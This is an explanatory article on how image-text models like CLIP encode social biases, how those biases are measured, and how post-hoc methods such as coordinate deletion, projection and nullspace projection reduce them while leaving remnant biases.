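# The limits of debiasing large vision-language models after training

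## How image-text models score matches and how they are corrected after training

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that processes images and text together. One widely used family gives an image and a text a single score, which is higher the better they match. Its best-known member is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use these models to search photo collections and sort pictures into categories, and parts of them are also used in image generators and in chat systems that accept pictures.

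The scores carry social biases. For example, CLIP places "nurse" unusually close to "female" and "doctor" unusually close to "male" (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*). Post-hoc debiasing is the attempt to reduce such biases after training. What it can achieve depends on how the model computes the scores.

### From a picture and a caption to one number

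CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length (512 numbers in the smaller versions of CLIP), so we can picture each as an arrow in a shared space with that many dimensions. The information lies in the direction of the whole arrow, so no single number in the list stands for "beard", "outdoors" or "woman".

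Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v* the formula, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) writes out for this model, is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so doubling the length of either arrow doesn't change the score. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a sum of 24 and each have length 5, so their score is 24/25 = 0.96. Scores run from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the top of the fraction is the score.

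The encoders acquire useful directions through contrastive training. OpenAI collected 400 million images from the web together with the texts that accompanied them. Training proceeds in batches of *N* such pairs. The model scores every image in the batch against every text, which yields *N* × *N* scores, of which only *N* belong to true pairs. For image *i*, the training procedure then computes a penalty, the loss:

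$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{\,t\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and *t* is a learned scale factor. The loss is near zero when the true text scores far above all the others in the batch. A second loss is calculated the same way from texts to images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the two losses together. This moves true pairs closer together in the shared space and other pairs farther apart.

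*Generative Models* (2026) points out that the only training signal is which text came with which image. Nobody labels the objects, the people or their jobs. Any visible feature that helps the model pick the right text out of the batch therefore lowers the loss, whether it is a stethoscope or the gender of the person wearing it.

Later models have kept the two encoders and changed the details. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor from Google DeepMind that treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together, in batches of about 32,000. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object categories, a SigLIP 2 model classifies 78.2% of images correctly, against 68.3% for an original CLIP model with an image encoder of the same type and size.

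### One table of scores, two uses

Suppose a collection holds three photographs, and someone scores them against three captions. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | "a photo of a doctor" | "a photo of a nurse" | "a photo of a guitarist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A: woman in scrubs | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Photo B: man in scrubs | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Photo C: person with a guitar | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

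Image search compares the scores in a column of the table. For the text "a photo of a doctor", it ranks the photographs B, A, C. Classification compares the scores in a row to find the best caption for a photo, which is "a photo of a nurse" for photo A and "a photo of a doctor" for photo B. Practitioners call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples of the categories. The user only writes the category names into a template such as "a photo of a …".

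If the two people in scrubs are both doctors, the same small skew in the scores has caused both a lower search ranking and a wrong label. The gaps are only 0.02 and 0.03, but ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and classification multiplies the gaps by a scale factor set during training. With a factor of 100, a lead of 0.03 becomes odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of "nurse".

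A correction can change the embedding of a caption or a photograph. Changing one caption's embedding alters a whole column of the table, and so affects that caption's score with every photograph in the collection, while changing one photograph's embedding alters a single row.

### Where the group associations come from

Contrastive training pulls a text's embedding towards the embeddings of the images that accompany it, and so towards whatever those images have in common. If the word "nurse" appears on web pages mostly with pictures of women, its embedding moves towards the features the encoder uses to represent women.

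Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced this in a public collection of web images and texts that other groups have used to train CLIP models. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million depicted people. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher. For gender, counts of how often each word occurred with men and with women accounted for some 60 to 70% of the variation in bias from word to word in the trained models. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few images of non-white people occurred with those words.

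### Why people correct finished models

Few users can retrain a model on better data, which is the obvious remedy for bias. OpenAI needed 18 days on 592 graphics processors to train one of the large versions of CLIP, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion examples with up to 2,048 specialised chips. Outsiders also cannot obtain the dataset used to train the original CLIP, and even public datasets become incomplete over time. LAION-400M distributes web addresses instead of pictures, and Girrbach and colleagues could recover only about nine tenths of its image-text pairs.

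In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) argue for correcting a model after training when it is too large to retrain and its training data is unavailable. Otherwise, they recommend selecting the data carefully and paying attention to fairness from the start of training. They therefore treat correction after training as a second-best remedy, although their version took only about three hours on a single graphics processor.

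A biased score can be tackled at several points. Developers who control the training can change the data, as Tschannen and colleagues did when they filtered the examples for SigLIP 2 to weaken links with sensitive attributes. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, criticise this approach as computationally heavy and sensitive to its settings. Re-ranking leaves the model unchanged and reorders its results until each group reaches a set share. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced this method for all users of LinkedIn's recruiting search. Embedding-level correction keeps both encoders frozen, with their internal parameters unchanged, and alters only the embeddings being compared.

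Correcting an embedding has an advantage over re-ranking because the corrected embedding can be used for both search and classification. Re-ranking fixes only one list and requires knowing the group of every candidate in it. But if the correction removes information that the model needed to tell doctors from guitarists, every later use of the embedding will lack that information too.

### Faces and people for testing

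Studies in this field often use two collections of labelled photographs. FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 faces, mainly from the photo site Flickr, with labels for gender, age and seven race groups of roughly equal size. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe these faces as computer-generated. FACET (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) contains 32,000 images of 50,000 people, labelled with 52 occupations and activities, such as nurse or guitarist, and with perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone.

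The labels in both FairFace and FACET record how annotators perceived a person, which may differ from how that person identifies. Gustafson and colleagues left race out of FACET because they considered it not visually salient, and they forbid training on its labels. FairFace therefore often supplies the examples used to build a correction. It also remains a common test set. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) used it to audit how models associate faces with healthcare jobs.

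### Measuring who comes out on top

For search, the usual measure is MaxSkew@k, which Geyik and colleagues devised for lists of job candidates. It compares the share of each group *g* among the *k* best-ranked results with the share that the group ought to have:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k=\ln\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{desired share of } g}$$

MaxSkew@k is the largest skew of any group. For example, if a pool of faces is half men and half women, and 70 of the top 100 search results are men, the skew is ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew@100 is therefore 0.34. A value of 0 means every group has exactly its desired share.

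The desired share is a choice, which Geyik and colleagues say could be based on the make-up of a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. In one of their examples, 60% of the qualified candidates are women and the top 100 contains 80 women. MaxSkew is ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 if the desired share matches the pool, and ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 if the target is equal numbers of women and men.

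Berg and colleagues applied the measure to image search. They used neutral captions, which should fit all groups equally well. For one such caption, "a photo of a smart person", the top results from uncorrected CLIP were heavily male. They distinguished these captions from texts like "19th century dockworker", where history justifies an uneven result. Averaged over their captions, with *k* = 1,000 and FairFace as the image pool, one version of CLIP had a MaxSkew of 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race.

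Berg and colleagues conclude that the racial bias is more than twice the gender bias. That comparison is doubtful because the scale depends on the number of groups. The measure cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 with two equal groups, but it can reach ln 7 = 1.95 with seven. The gender result is about 34% of its maximum, and the racial result is about 28%. The score also depends on the pictures used, and the same model scored only 0.034 for gender on UTKFace, another collection of faces. A MaxSkew value therefore describes a model with a particular set of captions and pictures, and a low value on one benchmark is weak evidence about any other.

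### Measuring what an embedding contains

MaxSkew measures only search results. To check whether an attribute is still present in the embeddings, researchers use a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced for studying the inner layers of neural networks. They compute embeddings of labelled faces with the frozen model and train a simple classifier on them. For each group, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the group with the highest total. Finally, the researchers measure how often the classifier is right on faces it was not trained on.

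Zhao and colleagues ran such probes on CLIP embeddings of FairFace images before any correction. The probes predicted gender correctly in 94.7% of cases (50% by guessing), race in 71.4% (14.3%) and age group in 60.2% (11.1%). Any later step that uses the embedding can use the information a probe recovers, though a particular search might not. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a more flexible classifier might succeed where a linear one fails.

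### Measuring who gets the wrong answer

There is no correct set of photographs for "a smart person", but even when a task has right answers, a model's average accuracy can hide a group on which it often fails. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed groups by combining the correct answer with an attribute that should be irrelevant to it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the attribute was gender, which made four groups. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. A conventionally trained image classifier reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men made up less than 1% of the pictures, so the average would barely change even if the classifier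 got every one of them wrong.

CLIP has the same weakness when used zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. For a large version of the model, *PRISM* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 87.6% on CelebA and a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. The gap is much wider on Waterbirds, a test set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that often, but not always, match the kind of bird. CLIP classifies 89.3% of those pictures correctly overall and 36.4% in the worst group.

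## What counts as an overt association and what counts as a remnant bias

An overt association is a measurable difference between groups in match scores or search results, for one named attribute and one set of captions. For example, Berg and colleagues measured a gender MaxSkew of 0.233 on uncorrected CLIP with neutral captions. A correction passes if this number falls to about zero.

A remnant bias is any group-related distortion that survives a correction, whether or not the standard test shows it. If a correction lowers the skew from 0.233 to 0.1, the remaining 0.1 is a remnant that the test shows. Cases are harder when the test gives a value near zero and the distortion lies outside what it measures. Researchers first drew this distinction for words, two years before CLIP appeared.

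### Gender in corrected word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a single word. Programs learn these lists from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure of gender bias in them. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the bias of a word *w* is

$$\text{bias}(w)=w\cdot(\textit{he}-\textit{she})$$

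The result is positive for a word closer to "he", negative for a word closer to "she", and zero for a word equally close to both.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods that reduce this number. Bolukbasi and colleagues' own method, Hard-Debiased, edits finished embeddings. It sets the gender component of every word to zero, except for words like "mother" and "queen" whose meaning includes gender, and makes the neutral words equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. GN-GloVe (Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2018) trains embeddings from scratch and concentrates gender information in the last number of each embedding, which users can then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias without hurting performance on standard word-similarity tasks.

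Gonen and Goldberg set aside the inherently gendered words and ranked the rest by their bias before correction. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and split them into two clusters with k-means, which groups points by closeness without using labels. For the neighbour test, they calculated the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had originally been male-biased, and correlated that share with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions. Finally, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others.

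| Test | Before Hard-Debiased | After Hard-Debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the clustering and classifier tests. Gonen and Goldberg also checked whether female names like Amy and male names like John still differed in their associations with family and career words, with arts and mathematics, and with arts and science. All three differences remained statistically significant under both debiasing methods, although the arts and science difference was only barely significant under Hard-Debiased (*p* = 0.047).

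A little algebra explains why so much survived. Let *g* be the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and let *w*<sub>⊥</sub> be what is left of *w* without its component along *g*. The similarity of two words is then

$$w\cdot v = w_\perp\cdot v_\perp + (w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

Removing the gender direction deletes only the last term, the product of the two words' gender components. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and a gender component of −0.2 each. The deleted term is 0.04, and after both embeddings are rescaled to length 1, their similarity is still 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this effect and called it indirect bias, but they did not measure how much of it remained after correction.

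The clustering result probably overstates the remnant. The most biased words differ in subject as well as in gender, with "breastfeeding" and "bra" at the female extreme and "rookie" and "journeyman" at the male extreme. Embeddings free of stereotypes would also separate baby care from sport. The professions are a fairer test because they all name jobs. Hard-Debiased weakened the correlation more for professions than for words in general, but 0.606 is still high.

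Berg and colleagues cite this result as their reason for not correcting CLIP at the embedding level. Instead, they trained a short array of extra inputs to go in front of every caption. This changes how captions match photographs but leaves the photographs' embeddings unchanged, so any grouping by gender among the photographs survives their method too.

### Five kinds of remnant in image search

After a correction, the attribute may still be readable from the embeddings, members of a group may still cluster together, and other features may still act as proxies for the attribute. Results may still be skewed for captions, attributes or combinations of attributes that nobody tested. The bias may also have flipped to favour another group.

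Whether gender can still be read from corrected embeddings matters most when someone trains another program on them. Suppose a stock-photo site corrects its search until "a photo of a smart person" returns equal numbers of women and men, and then trains a program to reorder the results by what users click. If users click on men more often, that program can pick up gender from the embeddings and restore the old ranking. Corrected embeddings often still contain the information needed to do this. Zhao and colleagues found that a linear probe still recognised gender in about 94% of faces after one published correction.

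Clusters bias search results when the query is itself an image. If a user searches for images similar to a photo of a male engineer, the system compares the images directly, without captions. If photos of men still lie close together, the user will get mostly men. An attribute can be readable from the embeddings without forming such clusters. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that, for almost all the models tested, a nearest-neighbour classifier did little better than chance at identifying patients' race from the embeddings, while a small neural network could still identify it.

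A proxy for gender can skew a search even if gender itself no longer affects how well the caption matches an image. Suppose most female nurses in a collection wear pink scrubs and most male nurses wear blue. If "a photo of a nurse" matches pink scrubs better, women will still come first. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, mention average image colour and the person's pose as features known to correlate with gender in image collections. Facial expression may also be a proxy. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with artificial faces in which expression could influence CLIP's social judgements more than age did. Gonen and Goldberg considered proxies the real danger in their field too. Their example was a program that screens résumés and learns to favour men from stereotypical cues, without being given anyone's gender.

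Nobody can test every caption and every group. A team might balance its search for "smart" and "friendly" people by gender but never try "a photo of a homemaker", even though CLIP associates "homemaker" specifically with Indian women, according to another study that Girrbach and colleagues summarise. Measuring each attribute separately can also completely miss a skew across combinations of attributes. If a pool has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the top 100 search results are 50 white men and 50 Black women, MaxSkew is 0 for gender and 0 for race, but ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69 for the four combined groups.

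Measured bias also depends on the choice of pictures. Ramos and colleagues compared how evenly 29 CLIP models found the right captions for images of men and of women. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. Of the five subsets they examined, only watermarked photographs gave a ranking that clearly resembled the overall one.

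A flipped bias can escape notice because MaxSkew is the same whichever group is ahead. If men hold 70 of the top 100 places for "a photo of a doctor" before a correction and women hold 70 afterwards, MaxSkew is 0.34 in both cases, given a balanced pool. If women hold 60 afterwards, it falls to 0.18, which looks like a partial success. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shift in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, where neutralising an individual component of CLIP's image encoder that favoured one group could move predictions towards another group of the same attribute.

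### When information becomes bias

A serious objection to counting readable gender as a remnant bias is that a search engine needs information about gender to find "a photo of a woman". *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counts a representation as biased if a linear classifier can tell demographic groups apart with high accuracy. By that standard, every useful image search would be biased, because ranking photographs by their match with "a photo of a woman" is itself a linear classification, with the numbers in the caption's embedding as the weights. If no linear classifier could detect gender, this search would fail.

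The best reply is to separate the gender information in an embedding from its effect on the score. The formula for two words also holds for a photograph *u* and a caption *v*, and the gender direction contributes (*u*·*g*)(*v*·*g*) to their score. A probe can detect gender whenever *u*·*g* differs between women and men, but that difference changes the score only if *v*·*g* is also nonzero. Suppose photographs of men have a gender component of 0.2 and photographs of women one of −0.2. A neutral caption with a component of 0.05 then scores 0.02 higher with photographs of men. If the caption's component is 0, that gap disappears, although a probe can still detect gender in the photographs as easily as before. A caption that specifies gender, such as "a photo of a woman", should have a component far from zero.

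Information about a group becomes bias when it changes the results for a neutral caption, or when it causes more errors for one group in a task with correct answers. A group attribute that can still be read from the model after debiasing, or a group cluster that survives it, is a risk of bias. A ranking that has flipped to favor the other group is already biased, as is a skewed result for a neutral caption that was not tested. A proxy for the group becomes a problem once the results for a caption depend on it.

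Yasser and colleagues give a clear case of biased use. They had a CLIP model classify photographs from FACET into 42 occupations, and it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male doctors. To find out whether gender information contributed to such errors, they selected four of the image encoder's 384 attention heads (components whose outputs add up to the embedding) that carried a strong gender signal, and replaced each head's output with its average over all images. The statistical association between gender and predicted occupation fell from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose slightly. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not produce this effect. The model was using gender information to choose occupations, but the small drop suggests that most of the bias came through other parts of the model.

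### Do readable attributes predict biased results?

Studies of text models disagree on whether gender information in a model's internal representations predicts bias. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The model tended to recognise an occupation better in women than in men when more of its workers were women, with a correlation of 0.76. Training on a subset with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation lowered the correlation to 0.32, but gender remained about as easy to read from the representations. When they retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation returned to 0.70. In text search, however, *MultiContrievers* (2024) found that how easily gender could be read from the representations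 did not predict bias. Removing gender information did not eliminate the difference in performance between queries about women and queries about men, which suggests that the difference comes from the documents or the queries.

Chest X-rays allow a more direct test, because each image has a diagnosis and often a patient record. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 230,697 images and six frozen models, including CLIP, for its main test. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 by guessing, 1 if perfect). A linear probe read patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing the linear trace of sex lowered the AUROC for diagnoses by less than 0.001. The probe read heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing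 its trace lowered the AUROC for diagnoses by 0.018. How closely an attribute was tied to the diagnosis explained about half of the variation in these losses. Across nine models, the gaps in performance between racial groups were 30 to 75 times as large as the loss from removing the trace of race.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, obtained a different result when they removed linearly readable information about sex, race and age from X-ray embeddings. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, the rate for patients under 40 was originally 0.167 above the reference group's, and the removal reduced this gap to 0.054. For patients aged 80 and over, the gap changed sign, from −0.027 to +0.035. These figures average only three training runs, and a nonlinear probe could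 still partly recover sex from the corrected embeddings.

Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, but the gap between age groups did not narrow. The two findings are compatible because the measures differ. AUROC within an age group depends only on how the model ranks the patients in that group, while underdiagnosis depends on a threshold that is the same for everyone. If a model scores all younger patients as a little healthier than they are, their order stays the same, but more of the sick ones fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Image search resembles the threshold case because it ranks all groups together, so a small shift in one group's scores can move all its members up or down. Askari and Golnari's result is therefore the more relevant warning for search.

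Making an attribute unreadable can also do harm. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that readable group membership does not by itself explain unfairness, since features that a task needs may differ between groups. In one experiment on Dutch census records, they deleted half the positive cases from the group that already had fewer of them. They then trained a model to hide group membership. This reduced the AUROC of the best probe from 0.77 to 0.52, but the difference in error rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31. But they found that ordinary models encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required, and they regard this excess as a real risk.

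For CLIP itself, whether a bias counts as overt or remnant depends on how the embeddings are used. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied search without further training in two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another image-text model, in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. In one experiment, they measured how much closer each face was to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, then checked how pleasant the 500 best-matching texts were. Over all 114 analyses, the average correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the results was 0.83. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because both measures use the same similarity scores. They also measured associations between groups and words, not just whether group membership could be read from the embeddings.

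Ramos and colleagues found no such link after further training. They connected ten CLIP models to the same frozen language model and trained the connection on captioning images and answering questions about them. None of the 28 correlations between the original model's bias and the finished system's bias was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, but with only ten models a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. They argue that training pulls the different image embeddings towards a form that suits the language model, as the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. A bias left in CLIP's embeddings is thus more likely to reach users through direct image search than through a chat system with this additional training.

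## Deleting coordinates and directions from the embedding

The most direct way to correct an embedding is to delete the part that carries information about group. This takes only some labelled photographs or a few descriptive captions. Some methods delete coordinates, which are the individual numbers that make up the embedding. Others remove a direction in the embedding space, which can involve every coordinate.

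### Dropping coordinates

CLIP-clip, an early method of this kind, deletes coordinates. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, started with photographs labelled as showing men, women or neither. For each coordinate, they estimated the mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It is 0 if the coordinate contains no information about gender. They then deleted the coordinates with the highest mutual information from all image and caption embeddings and computed cosine similarity from the remaining coordinates.

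The main test dropped 100 of about 500 coordinates. It used captions from two photo collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, with gendered words replaced ("a little girl" became "a little child"), and counted men and women among the first ten results. On 1,000-image subsets of MS-COCO, men made up about 63% of the results that showed one gender before the deletion and about 60% after it. On Flickr30K, the right photograph came first for 63.9% of captions, down from 67.2%. When 400 coordinates were dropped, the right photograph came first for only 11.3% of MS-COCO captions, compared with 46.1% when 100 were dropped.

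The bias measure in this test keeps the sign of each caption's result, so a caption that returns mostly women can cancel out one that returns mostly men. Wang and colleagues avoided this in a second test by taking absolute values. For 100 occupations, they compared how well the job title matched photographs of men and of women in that job. After deletion, the average gap fell from 0.0111 to 0.0064, but it grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

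Berg and colleagues later ran CLIP-clip at three strengths on FairFace, and their results show how much performance is lost with each further reduction. Caption search is the share of Flickr30K captions whose own photograph is among the first five results.

| CLIP-clip setting | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Caption search | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Mild | 0.122 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
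| Medium | 0.073 | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| Strong | 0.056 | 63.7% | 55.8% |

The mild setting nearly halves the skew and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Going from medium to strong lowers the skew by only another 0.017 but reduces accuracy by 8.8 points. ImageNet consists largely of animals and objects, so this loss means the deleted coordinates also helped to distinguish breeds of dog or kinds of tool. This is over-debiasing, a correction that damages the model's ability to match images with texts. Berg and colleagues explain that no coordinate encodes only gender, so clipping always removes other information too.

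### Filling coordinates with neutral values

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) objected in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* that CLIP-clip scores each coordinate separately and so ignores how coordinates work together. Deletion also shortens the embedding, which is a problem for any program that expects a fixed number of inputs, such as a caption generator built on CLIP. Their method, SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing), overwrites coordinates instead of deleting them.

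SFID first trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, to predict gender from the embeddings of labelled faces. The forest scores each coordinate by how much it helps separate the genders, and SFID selects the 50 with the highest scores. It then takes the faces that the forest classifies with a confidence of at most 0.7 and averages their values in each selected coordinate. In every embedding it corrects, SFID replaces the selected coordinates with these averages. The method assumes that the averages are neutral because they come from faces whose gender the forest could not predict confidently. For captions, SFID does the same with short biographies instead of faces.

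SFID gives every photograph the same replacement values, so for a given caption they add the same amount to each photograph's dot product. In image search, SFID therefore works much like deletion. The replacement values can change the order of the photographs only by changing the length of each embedding, which the cosine formula divides by.

Even so, the choice of replacement values made a large difference in one experiment. Jung and colleagues measured skew among the top 100 results relative to each gender's share of the collection. With XVLM, another image-text model, skew was 0.446 before correction. It was still 0.446 when they filled the selected coordinates with random noise, but fell to 0.223 with zeros and 0.041 with the neutral averages. Noise also reduced accuracy in naming occupations from 55.7% to 42.9%. In the main test, averaged over ten subsets of Flickr30K, SFID lowered XVLM's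 skew only from 0.236 to 0.203, so the figure of 0.041 isn't typical of the method.

### Removing a direction described in words

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, and the average for men were higher than the average for women by 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Deleting the second coordinate would leave the difference of 0.6 in the first and destroy everything else the second represented. We could instead remove only the component of each embedding along the difference between the averages, the vector (0.6, 0.8). This would make the two averages equal and preserve all variation perpendicular to that vector. The operation is a projection, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already used it on word embeddings.

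Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, brought projection to CLIP without using any labelled photographs. They describe the unwanted attribute in captions, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and place the embeddings of these captions side by side as the columns of a matrix *A*. The projection matrix is

$$P_0=I-A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}$$

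where *I* leaves an embedding unchanged and the second term picks out the part of it that can be built from the columns of *A*. With a single column *a*, the corrected embedding of a caption *z* is

$$P_0z=z-\frac{a\cdot z}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

Multiplying by *P*<sub>0</sub> removes every combination of the chosen captions, including their sum and their difference. It therefore also removes what "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" have in common, such as the idea of a photographed person.

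A few captions describe an attribute only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. They write pairs of captions that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They then look for a matrix *P* that stays close to *P*<sub>0</sub> and brings the two members of each pair together:

$$\min_P\ \|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P\,d_k\|^2$$

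Here *n* is the number of pairs, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the two caption embeddings in pair *k*, and λ sets how much the pairs count. The solution needs no training:

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k\,d_k^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse matrix shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the pairs differ but, unlike a projection, never reduces those components to exactly zero. For example, with one pair whose difference has length 0.3 and λ = 1,000, the value used in the experiments, it divides the component along that difference by 1 + 1,000 × 0.3² = 91.

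Calibration produced most of the gain on Waterbirds, where backgrounds mislead the model. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% before correction, 48.1% with projection alone and 74.0% with calibration. On CelebA's hair-colour task, with the larger ViT-L/14 version, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 72.8% to 71.1%, and calibration raised it to 76.1%.

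The results for image search were uneven. Chuang and colleagues measured MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace with ten neutral captions:

| Attribute | ViT-B/32: before | ViT-B/32: after | ViT-L/14: before | ViT-L/14: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.206 | 0.102 | 0.206 | 0.200 |
| Race | 0.743 | 0.638 | 0.768 | 0.461 |
| Age | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.703 | 0.662 |

The same method halved the gender skew in the smaller model but barely changed it in the larger one, where the method worked best on race. This is likely because the method learns its directions from captions alone. If the direction from "female" to "male" among the captions differs from the direction from women to men among the photographs, a corrected caption can still match photographs of one gender more closely. How well the two directions align may vary between models.

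Since the method edits only captions, a linear probe would recognise gender in the photographs exactly as well as before.

### Learning the directions from data

People who choose directions by hand can only remove what they think of. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions instead. Their procedure, iterative nullspace projection, was developed for text and has three steps:

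1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings. With two groups, its weights form a single arrow *w*.
2. Remove the component of every embedding along *w*, so that *x* becomes *x* − ((*x*·*w*)/(*w*·*w*)) *w*. The product of each new embedding with *w* is 0, and the classifier can no longer tell the embeddings apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed embeddings and remove its direction too. Continue until no new classifier does better than guessing.

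The method is named after the nullspace of *w*, the set of all vectors whose dot product with *w* is 0. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the method never removes the same information twice. If an attribute has more than two groups, each classifier yields several directions.

Removing learned directions from word embeddings worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten differences between words such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier still classified words as originally male-biased or female-biased with 80.7% accuracy. Its accuracy was 54.4% after they removed ten learned directions, and at chance after 35. But a small neural network still recovered the original bias with 85.0% accuracy after all 35, because the procedure only removes information that a linear classifier can use. Much of the bias also remained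 on the neighbour test from *Lipstick on a Pig*, where the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Hiding gender in richer representations took many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, one after another, to hide it in biographies encoded by the language model BERT. The typical gap between women and men in how often a program correctly identified their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but the program's overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

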